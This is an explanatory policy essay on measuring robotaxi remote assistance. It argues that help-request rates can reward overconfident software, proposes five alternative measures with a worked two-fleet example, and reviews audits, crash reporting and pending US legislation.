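Suppose two robotaxis each come up behind an oddly parked lorry. One car's software estimates a 95% chance that it can pass, but requests help anyway. The other's estimates an 80% chance and passes without asking. The second car would have a lower rate of help requests even though it made the worse decision. If companies had to publish only this rate, the easiest way to improve it would be to let their cars proceed with less confidence.

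The request rate can also change when the software's driving ability doesn't. Waymo's fix for blackouts, for example, lowers the rate without making the cars better at recognising a dark traffic light. California's freeway ban leaves Waymo's cars there with a higher share of city driving, where they probably need more help per mile, so the rate could rise with the same software.

Waymo prefers to be judged on crashes. It told Markey that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas. The comparison is Waymo's own, but a gap that large makes it unlikely that assistants often cause serious crashes. Like the Air Force's rate, though, Waymo's figure leaves out failures that don't end in a crash, such as the 40-minute delay to an ambulance in San Francisco and the school bus incident in Austin.

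### Five measures

The failures in Austin and San Francisco suggest a short list of things to count instead.

| Measure | How to count it | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | Per 1,000 answers, in a random sample that someone else grades without seeing the original answer | Poor training, tired staff or unclear prompts |
| Wrong answers the car accepted | Per million miles | Software that trusts people too much |
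| Waiting time | Share of requests from cars stopped in traffic that wait over 30 seconds, with the busiest hours shown separately | Too few staff |
| Immobilizations | Per million miles, with the length of each | Cars that block streets |
| Missed requests | Per million miles, counting cases where the car should have asked but didn't | Overconfident software |

The request rate still belongs beside these measures, because it shows how much work the staff have. It just shouldn't be the score.

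Companies already hold much of the data, so the main new work would be agreeing on definitions. Waymo told Markey that it judges its assistants on correctness and handling time. Motional tracks how long its staff take to connect and to resolve a request, and Tesla audits random help requests. May Mobility regularly searches a database of its assistants' interactions for ones they could have handled better.

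Missed requests are the exception because the logs don't include questions the car never sent. A company would have to look for signs of them among hard braking, traffic violations and complaints. The count would always be incomplete, but without it, the car that guessed about the lorry would score better than one that asked.

### How two fleets can swap places

Suppose two fleets each drive a million miles. Fleet A's cars request help often, including with easy scenes. Fleet B's cars request help only when they are badly stuck, so their requests are harder to answer.

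| Per million miles | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that staff answer | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong answers per 1,000 | 1 | 4 |
| Total wrong answers | 100 | 40 |
| Share of wrong answers the car accepts | 5% | 30% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 5 | 12 |
| Immobilizations | 20 | 8 |

Fleet B looks ten times better on requests per mile and blocks the road less than half as often, but its cars act on more than twice as many wrong answers. A fire chief might prefer Fleet B because it keeps roads clearer, while a school might prefer Fleet A because its cars act on fewer wrong answers.

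Choosing between the fleets means deciding how bad each failure is. If acting on a wrong answer is *w* times as bad as an immobilization, Fleet A's total harm is 5*w* + 20 and Fleet B's is 12*w* + 8. Fleet A is better if *w* is above about 1.7. A regulator who published only a combined score would be choosing *w* for everyone, so it seems better to publish the measures separately.

The example also shows why accepted wrong answers are hard to count. In Fleet A, they make up one answer in 20,000. Someone who graded 1,000 answers at random would expect to find one wrong answer, but would have only about a 5% chance of finding one that the car had accepted.

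Software could narrow the search by comparing the assistant's answer with what the car sees a few seconds after it moves off. The car often has a better view by then, for instance of a bus's stop arm. People would then review the contradictions. This would miss scenes that the car never understands, so the company would still need the random sample.

### Audits, crash reports and investigations

In 2025, Waymo had TÜV SÜD, an international certification organisation, audit its remote assistance against the industry's best practice. Waymo says it believes it is the first company to be audited this way. According to its letter to Markey, the auditors spent several days at a remote assistance site, examined training and daily operations, and checked whether the staff were assisting rather than driving. They confirmed that Waymo followed the best practice.

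An outside audit is better than none, but this one checked whether Waymo had good procedures and followed them. Nothing in Waymo's description suggests that the auditors measured how often assistants were wrong. The wrong answer in Austin, which came within weeks of the end of the audit year, shows why an audit of procedures can't replace a count of errors. The audit may still have been careful, since even a well-run programme will make some mistakes.

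California's April 2026 regulations come closer to measuring results, using the companies' reports of immobilized vehicles and notices of noncompliance written by police rather than the companies. Both kinds of record could miss a wrong answer from a remote assistant.

NHTSA requires companies to report crashes. Zoox told Markey that its reports would show whether remote guidance had played a part, and both Zoox and Waymo let the public read their crash descriptions in full. May Mobility referred Markey to the same data when he asked about crashes involving remote staff. The data are of limited use for finding such crashes, because NHTSA's own analysis had no category for remote staff and a reader would have to go through the descriptions one by one. The reporting requirement also doesn't cover incidents without a crash, such as the one in Austin.

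The public knows about the assistant's "No" in Austin because the NTSB investigated. NTSB reports are the closest robotaxi equivalent to the Air Force's published accident investigations, but the agency can investigate only a few cases.

Robotaxi companies could also borrow the idea behind the privileged safety investigation. Waymo decertifies assistants immediately for mistakes, so an assistant who realises a minute later that an answer was wrong has a reason to keep quiet, especially if nothing bad happened. A confidential reporting channel, separate from discipline, would probably reveal more of these mistakes. The company would still have to publish its error counts, or the public would learn less than it does from the Air Force.

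### Washington since March

Markey sent the request to NHTSA on 31 March 2026 and announced the same day that a bill would soon follow, with standards for where remote operators work, what qualifications they need, how much delay is acceptable and what companies must report (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). As of early December, there seems to be no public reply from NHTSA, no federal investigation of remote assistance across the industry, and no published text of the bill.

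An earlier bill, the AV Safety Data Act, would supply some of the missing data. The bill, which the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced in January, would have NHTSA collect figures on miles travelled, unplanned stoppages and injuries. Dividing stoppages by miles would give an immobilization rate for every company in the country. Representative Kevin Mullin had introduced the House version in July 2025. In July 2026, he also introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, which would set national standards to keep robotaxis from impeding emergency crews (ABC7 San Francisco, *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis*, 2026). Neither bill seems to have become law.

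The administration has concentrated on how the cars behave. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the administration was developing safety requirements for that behavior. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* reports that the Transportation Department has also urged companies to stop their cars from getting in the way of police, fire engines and ambulances. When NHTSA asked for comments on its updated framework for automated vehicles, NACTO, an association of city transport officials, sent a letter, *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026), pressing it to address the needs of cities and first responders.

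There is a good case for regulating the cars' behaviour first, because a car that blocks an ambulance does the same harm whether the software, the remote assistant or the phone network was at fault. But to prevent the next case, a regulator has to know which was at fault, and for that it needs the companies' logs of requests and answers. NHTSA could ask for these logs in its review of Waymo's school bus recall, which opened in November. It could start by checking how many of the cars that passed a bus had first sent a request to a remote assistant.
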